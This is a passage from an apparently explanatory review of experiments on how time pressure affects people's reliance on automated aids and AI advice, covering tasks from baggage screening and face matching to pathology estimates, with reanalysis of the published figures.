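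None of the three explanations covers the same laboratory's earlier luggage experiments, in which people with a highly reliable aid also did no better under time pressure and mostly scored lower than the aid alone.

### Letters in simulated medical images

In *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support* (2022), the Berlin researchers Rieger and Manzey combined a highly reliable aid with the method of uncovering an image by mouse. People searched for target letters in a simulated medical image, either on their own or with the aid. Time pressure changed from trial to trial in Experiment 1 but stayed the same for a whole block in Experiment 2, which gave people a chance to settle into a way of working.

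In both experiments, time pressure reduced sensitivity when people worked alone but not when they had the aid. People also searched less of the image under time pressure, and less with the aid than without it. At every level of time pressure, people using the aid had lower sensitivity than the aid alone.

The aid protected people from a loss that they suffered under time pressure without it, so it is worth having for an employer who can't remove the deadline. But with or without time pressure, people using the aid scored lower than they would have by accepting its every verdict. Rieger and Manzey describe the effects of time pressure as "ameliorated", a weaker claim than Rice and Keller's.

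They take the reduced search as a sign that people followed the aid without checking it thoroughly. This is consistent with the team scoring lower than the aid, because people who search less don't necessarily overrule the aid less often. Under a deadline, people may check fewer images or check each one less carefully, and a careless check can lead to a worse decision than no check at all.

After a "target" verdict, people may stop searching too early and treat not having found a target as evidence that there is none. The table above applies equally to letters. If the aid is 95% accurate, there is still a 90% chance that a target is present when someone has uncovered half of the image without finding one. People who search less of the image before answering "no target" are more likely to be wrong.

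After a "no target" verdict, the risk is a false sighting. Suppose a careful searcher recognises 90% of the targets and mistakes something harmless for a target in 5% of the images without one. If this person sees a target after the 95% aid has reported none, there is a 49% chance that it's real, so overruling the aid gains nothing. If haste lowers the recognition rate to 80% and raises the rate of false sightings to 10%, the chance drops to 30%.

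When time pressure makes people check an aid's verdicts less often and less accurately, the two effects on joint accuracy can nearly cancel out. Suppose an aid is 95% accurate on 1,000 images. An unhurried person checks 60% of the images, and among those overturns 10% of the aid's correct verdicts and catches 60% of its errors. This person loses 57 correct verdicts and fixes 18 errors, for a joint accuracy of 91.1%. A hurried person checks only 40% of the images, and among those overturns 14% of the correct verdicts and catches 45% of the errors. This person loses about 53 correct verdicts and fixes nine errors, for a joint accuracy of 90.6%. Both results are about four points below the accuracy of the aid alone.

 

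The amount of searching is also an imperfect measure of dependence. People searched less under time pressure partly because they had less time, which would be true even without an aid. Their stable sensitivity with the aid is better evidence. Time pressure reduced sensitivity in the unaided condition, so people who maintained it with the aid were probably relying on the aid more.

These results also complicate the idea that an aid protects people from time pressure only if its advice comes last. People searched less when they had the aid, so they presumably knew its verdict, or at least expected one, while searching. If they saw the verdict first, a highly reliable aid can protect people in that order too, and the harm in the first luggage experiment must have had another cause, such as X-ray images being harder than letters.

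### Would professional screeners behave the same way?

The luggage experiment with the mouse used novices, and Liechty recruited from a university community. Professionals know the images better and may have learned on the job how far to trust an alarm. *Automation reliability, human–machine system performance, and operator compliance* (Hügli, Merks and Schwaninger, 2020) reports a test of 122 airport security screeners, who did a simulated X-ray task with a system that detects explosives in cabin baggage. CASRA (2021), the research institute behind the study, used it to draw up recommendations for airports. The researchers varied the quality of the aid but not the time limit, so the study bears on dependence in general rather than under time pressure.

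The aid helped the screeners little when they did well without it and were confident. When their unaided performance was lower, they were less confident, and an aid with a high d′ helped them a lot. By this account, the aid's benefit depends more on how well someone can find a particular kind of target than on whether they are a professional. A professional looking for a well-hidden bomb may be in much the same position as a novice looking for a knife. If a deadline made professionals defer to the aid on targets they find easily, it could do harm by preventing corrections they could otherwise make.

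In the study, compliance also depended on the aid's positive predictive value, the share of its alarms that are correct. With a false-alarm rate of 20% and a predictive value of 0.3, screeners ignored about half of the correct alarms on difficult targets. Hügli and colleagues call this a strong cry-wolf effect, in which people stop heeding alarms that are usually false.

Overruling such an aid can make sense if only accuracy matters. Out of 100 alarms, 70 are false, so a screener who rejected alarms at random would be right 70% of the time. But if the other 30 are for bombs that are hard to detect and the screener ignores half of them, 15 bombs get through. If a deadline made this screener follow every alarm, accuracy would fall but the screener would catch more bombs. Hügli and colleagues recommend giving operators clear instructions on how to respond whenever the predictive value is below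 0.5.

Laboratory experiments seldom create this situation, because they put a target in half of the images. If only one bag in 100 contained a weapon, the 85%-accurate aid from the mouse experiment, with its hit and false-alarm rates unchanged, would correctly flag about 97 bags out of 10,000 and wrongly flag about 2,640. Fewer than 4% of its alarms would be correct, compared with 78% in the experiment. Even for an aid that is 95% accurate on both kinds of bag, only about 16% of alarms would be correct. A novice may learn in the laboratory that a red dot usually means a weapon, but at an airport most red dots would be false alarms.

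Professionals may also work at a different pace. Security Magazine reported on a simple test in which officers of the US Transportation Security Administration and 93 Duke University undergraduates looked for a perfect letter T among 8 to 32 shapes. The students averaged 3.86 seconds per image and 82% accuracy, while the officers averaged more than six seconds and 87% to 88% accuracy. A five-second limit could therefore put more pressure on the professionals, because it would cut short the average officer's search but not the average student's. Among the most experienced officers, those who spent about the same time on every image were the most precise, and a deadline could also disrupt that steady pace.

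## Time pressure with advice on judgement and planning tasks, 2023–2026

In the luggage and letter-search experiments, people decided whether a target was present. From 2023 on, several research groups tested time pressure with advice on other decisions, such as which medicine to prescribe, how much of a tissue sample is tumour, or which vehicle to send on a mission. They usually called the adviser an AI, but most of these systems were simple even for their time. One was a program with planned errors, another a classifier based on word frequencies, and a third a cell detector trained on a single set of breast-cancer images. The experiments can show how people treat advice of a given quality, but not how good AI advice is today.

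The advisers in the tasks with medicines, tissue samples and hotel reviews were all far from highly reliable. In a master's thesis at Utrecht University, van Rossum (2025) varied both time pressure and the accuracy of the advice, but even the better adviser was right only 80% of the time.

### Following good advice and accepting bad advice

With an adviser like that, a single figure for dependence is a poor guide to how well people do. Suppose the adviser is right on 70% of two-choice questions, and three people each follow 70% of its advice.

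| Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | All advice followed | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 58% |
| 85% | 35% | 70% | 79% |
| 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

The first person follows advice at random and the third spots every error, yet their dependence is the same. Such differences are much smaller with a 95% accurate aid. Someone who follows 90% of its verdicts scores 86% if they reject verdicts at random, and 95% if they reject all the wrong ones. So the less reliable the adviser, the more important it is to measure responses to correct and wrong advice separately. Researchers call it "appropriate reliance" when people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice.

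*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Haduong and Smith, 2024) used two ratios that Schemmer and colleagues had defined in 2023. Participants answer on their own, see the advice, and then keep or change their answer.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is the share of wrong first answers that people correct after receiving correct advice.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) is the share of correct first answers that people keep after receiving wrong advice.

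If a deadline made people accept more advice, both good and bad, RAIR would rise and RSR would fall. If it made them keep their first answers more often, RAIR would fall and RSR would rise. A fall in both would mean that people had become worse at telling good advice from bad.

Researchers can't calculate either ratio when people see the advice before answering, because there is no earlier answer to compare with the final one. They can instead measure overreliance as the share of wrong advice that people's answers match, but hurried people may also reach the same wrong answers on their own more often.

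### Less time to look, or less time to reconsider

Cao and colleagues set separate time limits for people's first, unaided answer and for reconsidering it after seeing the AI's suggestion. The tasks involved spatial reasoning and estimating the number of items. Less time for the first answer did not consistently make people rely more on the AI, and the effect depended on the task. Less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less.

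Participants tended to keep their initial answers, which may explain the second result. Changing an answer takes time, so people who have to finish quickly may stay with the one they have.

If people did the same with a highly reliable aid, time pressure would widen the gap between the team's accuracy and the aid's. Suppose an operator is right 80% of the time alone and an aid, whose errors are independent of the operator's, is right 95% of the time, so that they disagree on 23% of cases. If the operator accepts the aid's answer in a random 60% of those disagreements, joint accuracy is 89%. If time pressure lowers that share to 30%, joint accuracy drops to 84.5%. This effect would be the reverse of what Rice and his colleagues found in their early experiments. It would be compatible with the luggage experiment in which late advice protected hurried people, because that experiment limited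 the time for inspecting the bag, not for reconsidering the answer.

### Sick aliens and an adviser that was 70% accurate

*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, by Siddharth Swaroop and three colleagues at Harvard, compared advice given before people answered with advice given after they had answered on their own. Participants played doctors treating aliens. Each alien came with a list of symptoms and its own rules linking symptoms to medicines, and participants chose one of five medicines. The best medicine earned one point, and a correct but less suitable one earned half a point. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a less suitable one 20% and a wrong one 20%, for an accuracy of 70% by the same scoring. It also gave a short reason that participants could check.

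The time pressure came from two clocks on the screen. One counted down the whole session, and the other counted down a recommended 60 seconds per alien, plus 20 seconds to reconsider when the advice came after their first answer. The digits turned red at zero, but participants could still answer.

In the second of two experiments, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with the clocks throughout or without them. Each arrow in the table goes from the result without clocks to the result with them. "Imperfect advice" means the AI recommended anything other than the best medicine.

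| | Accuracy | Seconds per alien | Imperfect advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | – |
| Advice first | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Own answer first, then advice | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |

When the advice came first, hurried people followed more of the imperfect advice (p = .008). This is good evidence that time pressure can raise dependence, at least on bad advice. The increase was smaller when people had to answer first, as expected if hurried people favour whichever answer they already have. But the two increases differ by only ten points, with a 95% margin of error of about 17 points calculated from the published standard errors, so the order of the advice may not have mattered.

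People with advice scored above the AI's 70% whether or not they were hurried. Time pressure reduced their lead by about three points, so this experiment does not support the idea that haste helps a team catch up with its adviser. Time pressure lowered scores by 15 points when people worked alone and by only three when they had advice. In this respect, the experiment resembles the Berlin group's experiment with simulated medical images.

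Accuracy fell by only about three percentage points under time pressure, less than the increase in following bad advice would suggest. The AI's advice was imperfect for 40% of the aliens, so following it 18 percentage points more often affected about 7% of all cases. If participants would otherwise have found the best medicine in those cases, accuracy should have dropped by between 3.6 points (if all of the extra bad advice was merely less suitable) and 7.2 points (if all of it was wrong). Hurried participants may often have missed the best medicine anyway, since rejecting one of five options still leaves four. They may also have followed more of the good advice, which would have offset some of the loss. Swaroop and colleagues did not report how often people followed correct advice, so we can't tell which it was.

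Speed also matters, along with accuracy per case, when there is a queue of patients. At the average speeds in the table, a participant given advice first would treat about 16 aliens in 20 minutes without the clocks, for roughly 12 points' worth of correct treatment, and about 29 with the clocks, for roughly 22 points' worth.

The researchers then split the people with advice into two halves by how much of the imperfect advice they followed. The more sceptical half did better than both the AI and the people without advice, with and without clocks. The other half did not reliably beat the AI. For this comparison, the researchers used the accuracy of the advice each participant had received, which removes the luck of a good or bad run. Part of the difference comes from how they formed the groups, because rejecting bad advice can raise a score. Still, the sceptical half mostly kept its advantage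 when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

A further analysis covered people who received a random mix of no advice, early advice and late advice under time pressure. On hard puzzles, those who tended to follow imperfect advice scored 55% when the advice came first and 70% when they had to answer first. The more sceptical people did about as well either way and were faster with the advice first. On easy puzzles, the order made little difference to accuracy in either group. Making people answer before they see the advice may therefore be worth the extra time mainly on hard cases, and only for some people. The researchers call this analysis exploratory, and each group had only about 20 people.

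### Once hurried, still hurried

The first alien experiment gave a weaker result. Its 159 participants worked in four five-minute blocks, with the clocks on in every other block. When the advice came first, they followed 51% of the imperfect advice with the clocks off and 56% with them on, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = .13).

Swaroop and colleagues think that the first timed block changed how people worked from then on. People who started with an untimed block were slower in it than in their next untimed block, which came after one timed block. Behaviour in the first block also predicted how much people later followed imperfect advice if the first block was timed (p = .006), but not if it was untimed (p = .64).

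Practice could explain some of this, because people had already spent ten minutes on the puzzles before their second untimed block. A group that did all four blocks without the clocks would have shown how much faster people become through practice alone.

The result resembles Rice and his colleagues' finding that students kept complying with a 95% reliable aid after the deadline was removed. That habit was useful with such a reliable aid, but a lasting habit of quickly following advice is much less desirable when the adviser gives imperfect advice 40% of the time. Carry-over also makes it harder to interpret experiments in which the same people work with and without time pressure. If the first hurried block affects the unhurried blocks that follow, the measured difference will be smaller than the real effect of time pressure.

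### Explanations under a time limit

Explaining the advice might help hurried people recognise when it is wrong. Tatasciore and Loft (2024) tested this in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, using a planning task in which participants chose the best uninhabited vehicle for a mission. An automated aid recommended one, and participants accepted or rejected the recommendation after either 12 or 25 seconds. Some displays were more transparent, showing more about how the aid had reached its recommendation.

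People who had 12 seconds to decide used the aid less accurately and felt a heavier workload. The more transparent display made their use of it more accurate and raised their trust, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. According to Salatino, Prével and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction*, the hurried participants in this experiment detected fewer of the aid's errors. Perhaps the display did not reduce the harm because people need time to read an explanation before it can help them find an error. But people who had to decide in 12 seconds still did better with the transparent display than without it, so removing the explanation would not have helped them.

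Haduong and Smith tested explanations with a much worse adviser. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with the AI's verdict. People are barely better than chance at this task. The AI was a word-frequency classifier that had been 86% accurate in earlier tests, but the researchers chose the reviews so that it was right on exactly half.

Each participant judged eight reviews under each of three payment rules. The first paid 50 cents for every correct answer. The second also deducted 80 cents for every wrong answer. The third paid 50 cents for a correct answer only if it came within 30 seconds, with a timer on the screen. One group of participants saw no explanations, a second saw the words that had influenced the classifier, and a third read a short justification written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT was given the classifier's verdict and told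 to argue for it, so it could have justified the opposite verdict just as fluently.

Both RAIR and RSR fell significantly under the time limit in the ChatGPT group (corrected p = .028 and .009). Haduong and Smith think that stressed participants relied more on the AI. The fall in RSR fits that explanation, as does one participant's comment that in the timed cases they "just went with" the AI's decision. But the fall in RAIR means that people corrected fewer of their own errors when the AI was right, which is the opposite of greater dependence. Together, the two ratios suggest that hurried people responded less sensibly to the advice, which an overall agreement rate might not have shown.

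These ratios are imprecise. The AI was right on only four of the eight reviews in each condition, and people's first answers were wrong on about half of them, so a participant's RAIR and RSR each depended on about two reviews. The time limit was also mild, because participants took about 30 seconds per review without it and 20 with it. Haduong and Smith attribute the poorer results to unnecessary rushing.

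Haduong and Smith report average accuracies before and after advice that are identical in all three groups, to two decimal places. They also report that the ChatGPT group was significantly more accurate than the other two. These results cannot both be right, so the experiment gives no dependable estimate of how the time limit affected joint accuracy.

Unlike time pressure, the threat of losing money made people take 40% longer over their first answer and 10% longer to consider the advice, but their accuracy hardly changed. So pressure to perform well does not necessarily make people hurry, and results on one kind of pressure may not apply to the other.

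### Pathologists with ten seconds

Most participants in these studies had no training in the task, but *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues, 2024) tested 28 people who worked with tissue samples professionally, 25 of them pathologists. They estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen.

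For half of the images in each round, a bar counted down ten seconds, and the image blurred after three quarters of that time. Participants could still enter an estimate afterwards. The AI detected cells very accurately in about half of the images and made many errors in the rest, so it was not highly reliable either.

An estimate can move part of the way towards the advice, so Rosbach and colleagues measured dependence with a score from 0 to 1:

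score = |final − own| / (|final − AI| + |final − own|).

"Own" is the expert's first-round estimate. If an expert first said 40%, the AI said 60% and the expert's final answer was 50%, the score is 0.5. The average score was 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, a significant difference (one-tailed p = .005). It would also be significant in a two-tailed test, which allows for a change in either direction (p of about .009).

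However, the score can rise even if people ignore the AI. Suppose the expert in the example ignores the advice, and their second estimate happens to differ from the first by four points, up or down. The score is then 0.20 or 0.14, averaging 0.17. If haste makes the second estimate differ by eight points, the average is 0.31. Estimates made in ten seconds are probably less stable than unhurried ones, so part of the increase from 0.49 to 0.55 may be noise. Comparing the experts' second estimates with and without the countdown, when they get no AI advice, would show how much.

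Rosbach and colleagues mainly studied confirmation bias, here the tendency to accept wrong advice more readily when it resembles one's own mistaken view. They expected time pressure to strengthen this bias but concluded that it weakened it. Their evidence comes from cases where the expert and the AI had erred in the same direction. For every percentage point between the AI's estimate and the expert's own, the final estimate stayed about 0.65 points away from the AI's without time pressure and 0.56 points away with it.

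The change could simply reflect the same small increase in dependence that the other score suggests, with no change in confirmation bias. If experts average the two estimates and give the AI's a weight of 35%, their final estimate will be 0.65 points from the AI's for every point of initial difference. If the weight rises to 44%, the gap falls to 0.56 points. A better test compared the weight people gave to advice close to their own estimate with the weight they gave to advice far from it, but the researchers did not report its results separately for hurried and unhurried estimates.

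### Officers with four seconds

Salatino and colleagues also expected time pressure to increase reliance on AI. In their experiment, 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels played drone operators and had 4 or 15 seconds to decide whether to attack. They worked with and without an AI, whose recommendation appeared after they had reviewed the scenario. The researchers do not report how accurate the AI was.

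The only reported effect on decisions came from the type of scenario. Participants attacked in 96% of the scenarios where an attack was clearly justified, 2% of those where it clearly wasn't, and 60% of those that posed a moral dilemma. The clear cases left little room for the AI's advice to change decisions. In the dilemmas, the share of attacks could hide an effect of the advice, because if the AI recommended attacking in some and holding back in others, participants could follow it much more closely without attacking more often overall. Counting how often they agreed with the AI would have been a better test.

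Time pressure made people feel slightly less responsible. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with four. Working with the AI lowered it from 75 to 69. Salatino and colleagues interpret the effect of time pressure as support for the idea that haste leads to overreliance. But people may feel less responsible for a decision they had to rush, whether or not they followed advice.

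### A queue of customers

In many workplaces, time pressure comes from a line of people waiting rather than a countdown for each decision. Snyder, Keppler and Leider (2026), in *Algorithm Reliance*, studied that kind of pressure in a laboratory experiment at the University of Michigan. The university's *Do algorithm technologies improve efficiency?* puts the number of participants at roughly 400. The article's journal issue had closed for submissions in December 2022, according to *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, a few weeks after ChatGPT launched.

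Participants recommended jokes to simulated customers. They saw each customer's ratings of four jokes and chose one of eight others that the customer might like. An algorithm suggested a joke based on the same four ratings and a database of other people's tastes, and participants could select its suggestion by clicking a button. According to the instructions that Snyder and colleagues published, the busiest condition had five rounds of five minutes, with a new customer every eight seconds on average. Pay depended on how much customers liked the jokes and how long they had waited, including time in line, so a slow decision could reduce what participants earned from every customer further back.

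The researchers varied how fast customers arrived and whether participants had a superior algorithm, an inferior one or none. A busier queue and a better algorithm both made people more willing to use the advice. Compared with having no algorithm, the superior one improved people's recommendations and the inferior one made them slightly worse. Joke recommendations aren't simply right or wrong, so the superior algorithm has no percentage of correct advice and can't be called highly reliable in the sense used for detection aids.

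Having an algorithm made participants faster only when the queue was busy and the algorithm was superior, although working faster would have benefited them in every condition. In the other conditions, they apparently spent the time they could have saved on deciding whether to trust the suggestion. With a busy queue and the superior algorithm, they served customers faster when they used it, and they accepted its advice increasingly often in later rounds.

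That increase over time could also mean that people with a busy queue follow the algorithm because they have learned that it is good, not because they are short of time. *Algorithm Reliance Under Pressure*, an earlier working paper from the project, reports that people generally relied very little on the algorithm, and that a busy queue raised their reliance more as the experiment went on. It attributes this growing effect to the extra experience and feedback that come with more customers. At one customer every eight seconds, about 37 arrive in a five-minute round, so people who keep up see many more examples of how well the algorithm does. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to give everyone the same number of customers and vary only the pace.

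## Identification tasks under time limits, 2025–2026

The joke experiment could not separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of practice with the algorithm. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Alysha Hua, Peter Hancock and Daniel Carragher (2025) gave every participant the same number of cases at each pace. Participants answered before seeing the aid's answer, so the researchers could see when they changed their minds.

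### Two seconds to compare two faces

Earlier face-matching research had found that people's confidence moved further towards a recognition system's advice when surgical masks covered the faces. Time pressure also makes the task harder, so Hua and colleagues expected it to increase dependence too.

Their 129 participants, US residents recruited online, judged whether the two photographs in a pair showed the same person. The 78 pairs were split into three blocks of similar difficulty. Each participant saw the faces for two seconds in one block, five in another and ten in the third. After the faces disappeared, participants answered "same" or "different" and marked the answer as a guess, probable or definite. The program then showed them their answer and the aid's verdict, and they gave a final answer. Neither answer had a time limit, but the faces did not reappear.

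The aid was based on a real face-recognition network that had classified all 78 pairs correctly. To create errors, the researchers reversed the network's classification of six pairs whose similarity scores were close to its threshold. Each block of 26 pairs contained two of these errors, so the aid was right on 92.3% of pairs, and the researchers told participants this figure.

The first answers in the table follow from the published averages. The gap is the difference between the final accuracy and the aid's 92.3%.

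| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Gain in points | Gap to the aid in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 | 14.7 |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 | 13.0 |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 | 12.5 |

The aid improved accuracy at every viewing time, and the gain was significantly larger with two seconds than with ten (p = .005). But final accuracy was clearly below the aid's own in all three blocks, and the gap was widest with two seconds. The early deadline experiments would predict the opposite. Hua and colleagues report no separate test of whether the final scores differed from each other, so the gap may not have widened under time pressure, though it did not close.

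People gained most when they had two seconds because they started from a lower score. In each block, seeing the aid's verdict closed about half the gap between their first score and the aid's (50%, 51% and 49%). By that measure, they used the aid about equally well at every pace.

### Did hurried people depend on the aid more?

The claim in the paper's title rests mainly on how often people switched between "same" and "different". They switched on 17.7% of trials with two seconds, 17.0% with five and 14.8% with ten. The rate with ten seconds was significantly lower than with either shorter time.

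As Hua and colleagues acknowledge, hurried people also had more answers to change. Their first answers were wrong more often, so they disagreed more often with an aid that was usually right. Dividing the number of switches by the number of initial errors gives nearly equal rates of about 48%, 49% and 46%. These rates are calculated from published averages and use initial errors in place of initial disagreements. The two differ on pairs where the aid was wrong, because the first answers that disagreed with the aid on those pairs were the correct ones.

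The published results allow a rough correction. Switching to the right answer raises accuracy and switching to the wrong one lowers it, so the number of each can be calculated from the total number of switches and the net gain in accuracy. Hua and colleagues also report how much accuracy fell on the pairs where the aid was wrong. The estimates below combine these figures.

| Viewing time | First answers that disagreed with the aid | Disagreements in which people switched | Final answers that departed from the aid | Departures that were correct |
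|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 36% | 49% | 18% | 10% |
| 5 seconds | 34% | 50% | 17% | 11% |
| 10 seconds | 33% | 45% | 18% | 16% |

By this estimate, people may have been slightly more willing to switch when hurried. If they had switched in 45% of disagreements with two seconds, as they did with ten, they would have changed about 16% of their answers. They changed 17.7%, so roughly half of the increase over the ten-second block came from having more disagreements. The other half may reflect greater willingness to follow the aid, but each person had only about nine disagreements per block, so the four-point difference in switching rates has a margin of error of at least four points. The researchers have published their data, so anyone could settle this by counting the actual disagreements.

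Participants' final decisions departed from the aid about as often with two seconds as with ten, so by that measure their dependence on it hardly changed. The aid led the hurried participants to change more of their answers, but this only made up for their less accurate initial answers. The gap was wider in the two-second block because a smaller share of the departures from the aid were correct.

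Participants also overruled the aid far too often at every pace. By the signal-detection calculation in the opening section, someone who is 68% accurate alone should overrule a 92.3%-accurate aid on fewer than one trial in 500, assuming independent errors. These participants did so on nearly one trial in five, although they knew the aid's accuracy. Hua and colleagues cite earlier face-matching research in which people failed to reach 100% accuracy even with an aid that never made a mistake.

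### Confidence and the aid's mistakes

People switched answers more often when they were less confident, but their confidence was a poor basis for deciding. When the aid was right, they changed 30% of the answers they had marked as guesses, 16% of the probable ones and 7% of the definite ones. These percentages include trials on which they already agreed with the aid. By a rough estimate, they corrected only 28% of the wrong answers they had called definite.

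Yet their definite first answers were right only 74% of the time, while the aid was right 92% of the time. People had reason to trust these answers more than guesses, but not more than the aid's. Confidence followed a similar pattern at all three viewing times, so there is little sign that people who had seen the faces for two seconds deferred because they felt less sure.

At every viewing time, people's accuracy fell after they saw a wrong verdict from the aid. The researchers had predicted that hurried people would accept more of the aid's mistakes, but the size of the fall did not differ significantly between viewing times (p = .29). Each block contained only two pairs on which the aid was wrong, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

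The same results are less reassuring when measured as the share of correct first answers that people gave up. When the aid was wrong, people abandoned 44% of their correct answers with two seconds, 45% with five and 31% with ten. When it was right, they corrected an estimated 50%, 51% and 47% of their wrong answers. Time pressure may therefore have made people follow bad advice considerably more often and good advice only slightly more often. In the hotel-review experiment's terms, relative self-reliance would have fallen while relative AI reliance stayed about level. However, a typical participant had only about one correct answer to abandon in each block.

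The choice of errors also made it hard for people to help. On the six pairs where the aid was wrong, slightly under half of participants' first answers were correct, which is below chance. The researchers had picked pairs that were close calls for the network, and people evidently found them hard too. If the aid had erred on obvious pairs, participants might have caught more of its mistakes, and the effect of viewing time could have been quite different.

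### An earlier attempt and the kind of time limit

This was the second experiment in the project. In the first, Hua and colleagues used a different set of faces, the short version of the Glasgow Face Matching Test 2. The results pointed in the predicted direction but were not significant, despite a large sample. The researchers thought people had done too well on their own to leave much room for improvement, so they chose harder pairs for the second experiment. They preregistered both experiments and report the first one openly.

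Their explanation is plausible, and it agrees with Tunstall and Rice's finding that time pressure helps less when targets are easy to find. But only the second of the two experiments produced a significant result. The best estimate would combine both experiments, and would probably show a smaller effect than the one in the second experiment.

The time limit also applied only to looking. Once the verdict appeared, people could take as long as they wanted to decide whether to accept it. A limit on that decision might have a different effect, since Cao and colleagues found that people with less time to reconsider usually relied on the AI less. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* cites another experiment with the opposite tendency, in which more time made people less inclined to stay close to the AI's recommendation.

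Even with ten seconds, participants could not check the aid's verdict against the faces, because the images were gone. An officer at a passport desk can look again at the feature that caused the doubt. The ten-second block therefore shows how people who had a good look at the faces respond to advice they can no longer verify. It isn't a good model of unhurried work with an aid.

### Friend or enemy aircraft

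Two surveys used a similar sequence of first answer, advice and final answer, but limited the time for the first answer. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), about 9,000 adults in nine countries had to say whether an aeroplane belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They judged by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail.

After five practice rounds with feedback and no time limit, participants completed five easier rounds and then five harder ones. They had ten or seven seconds to identify a plane whose features were partly or entirely hidden. In most rounds, they then received advice from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested. They could keep or change their answer.

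Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. After statistical adjustment for other differences, they switched more often in the harder rounds, by 3.5 percentage points with advice from the AI and 4.1 points with advice from the analyst.

In one respect, this is better evidence of dependence than the switches in the face-matching experiment. Horowitz and Kahn decided at random whether each piece of advice was right or wrong. If right and wrong advice were equally common, the advice contradicted people's first answers about half the time, however good those answers were. Doing worse in the harder rounds would then not have given people more disagreements to resolve, so they must have become more willing to change their answers. If people rarely abandoned an answer that the adviser had confirmed, an increase of 3.5 points over all rounds with AI advice would mean an increase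 of about seven points among the disagreements.

But the shorter time limit may not be the reason, because the harder rounds also hid more of the aeroplane and always came second, when people were more used to the advice and perhaps more tired. With one of the three features completely hidden, nobody could always work out the right answer, so it made sense to give the advice more weight even with plenty of time.

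The practice results make it even less likely that losing three seconds mattered much. On average, people got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right (53%), barely better than guessing between two options. Most could hardly do the task without a time limit, so they had little skill that a time limit could disrupt.

The survey also cannot show whether haste improves joint performance. If half of the advice was wrong, accepting all of it would have given a score of 50%. Testing the effect of haste with a highly reliable adviser would have required a different design, in which the researchers varied the time limit without changing the pictures.

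### The same aeroplanes at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports results from 236 cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point who did the aircraft task in May 2025. It compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice, compared with 23% for the civilians. They also scored higher in practice, with 77% correct against 52%. People who can identify the aircraft themselves have less reason to take advice that is often wrong, so the lower rate could reflect skill as much as an understanding of AI. The two surveys were also three years apart. But when Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and several other differences, the cadets were still less likely to follow wrong advice from the AI.

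The analysis of right and wrong advice covers only the easier rounds, so it does not compare the two time limits. In those rounds, the researchers report that cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9% of the time and civilians 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice about 45% of the time. The 45% figure is doubtful, but if correct, it would fit people's general tendency to overrule good aids.

Kahn and colleagues say the analysis covers rounds in which the AI contradicted the first answer. The civilians completed about 3,500 easier rounds, of which around 1,580 should have included AI advice. Random advice would have contradicted the first answer in about half of those, or 790, but the analysis has 1,592 rounds. It therefore seems to include the rounds in which the person and the AI agreed from the start. If so, someone who correctly identified a plane, saw the AI agree and kept the answer would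 count as having rejected correct advice.

The comparison of people who followed wrong advice is easier to trust, because following it meant switching to a wrong answer. But the 45% figure is not a reliable estimate of how often people overrule a correct AI.

### Four seconds for an attack decision

Salatino and colleagues' drone experiment used a stricter cutoff than the aircraft and face-matching studies. If participants had not decided whether to attack within the time limit, which was either 4 or 15 seconds, the program moved on to the next scenario. They were supposed to face 15 moral dilemmas, 15 clear cases for attacking and 15 clear cases for holding back under each combination of time limit and AI support.

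Four seconds was probably enough for the clear cases, which participants almost always got right. The limit may have been more demanding in the dilemmas, where they had to weigh several risks. Their sense of responsibility also fell most in the dilemmas, from an average rating of 73.8 with 15 seconds to 70.3 with four.

The published statistics imply that the analysis of attacks included about 28 of the 36 participants, while the analysis of responsibility included 34. Salatino and colleagues do not explain the difference or say how they treated scenarios in which time ran out. If hurried participants ran out of time more often, leaving out those scenarios could have hidden an effect of the time limit on attacks.

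After each decision, participants saw an image of its outcome, which could be good or bad whether or not they had attacked, so a justified attack could end badly. This may be realistic, but it makes it harder to learn from the outcomes whether the AI gives good advice.

### How realistic are the time limits?

Researchers also use time limits for reasons other than studying haste. *Testing the effects of presentation modality and presence of similarity percentages* (2026), a face-matching study based on Italy's automatic image recognition system, set a limit without telling participants exactly how long they had. This was meant to make conditions more uniform and discourage exhaustive comparisons. An experiment that gives everyone the same limit can't show whether a shorter one would increase dependence on the aid.

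According to the Italian study, trained operators who use such systems usually have time to deliberate and check again. The pressure on them comes from responsibility for the consequences of a mistake. At passport control, however, time is limited, and Hua and colleagues cite target times of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. This is still many times longer than the two seconds in their hardest condition, although an officer has to do more in that time than compare two faces.

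Hua and colleagues suggest testing a single limit for the whole task, such as ten minutes for all the pairs. Earlier research found that this kind of limit can harm face matching more than a strict limit on each pair. With a single limit, people could also accept an aid's answer quickly when it matched their first impression and spend the time saved on pairs where they disagreed with it. They can't carry time over in this way when each pair has its own limit.
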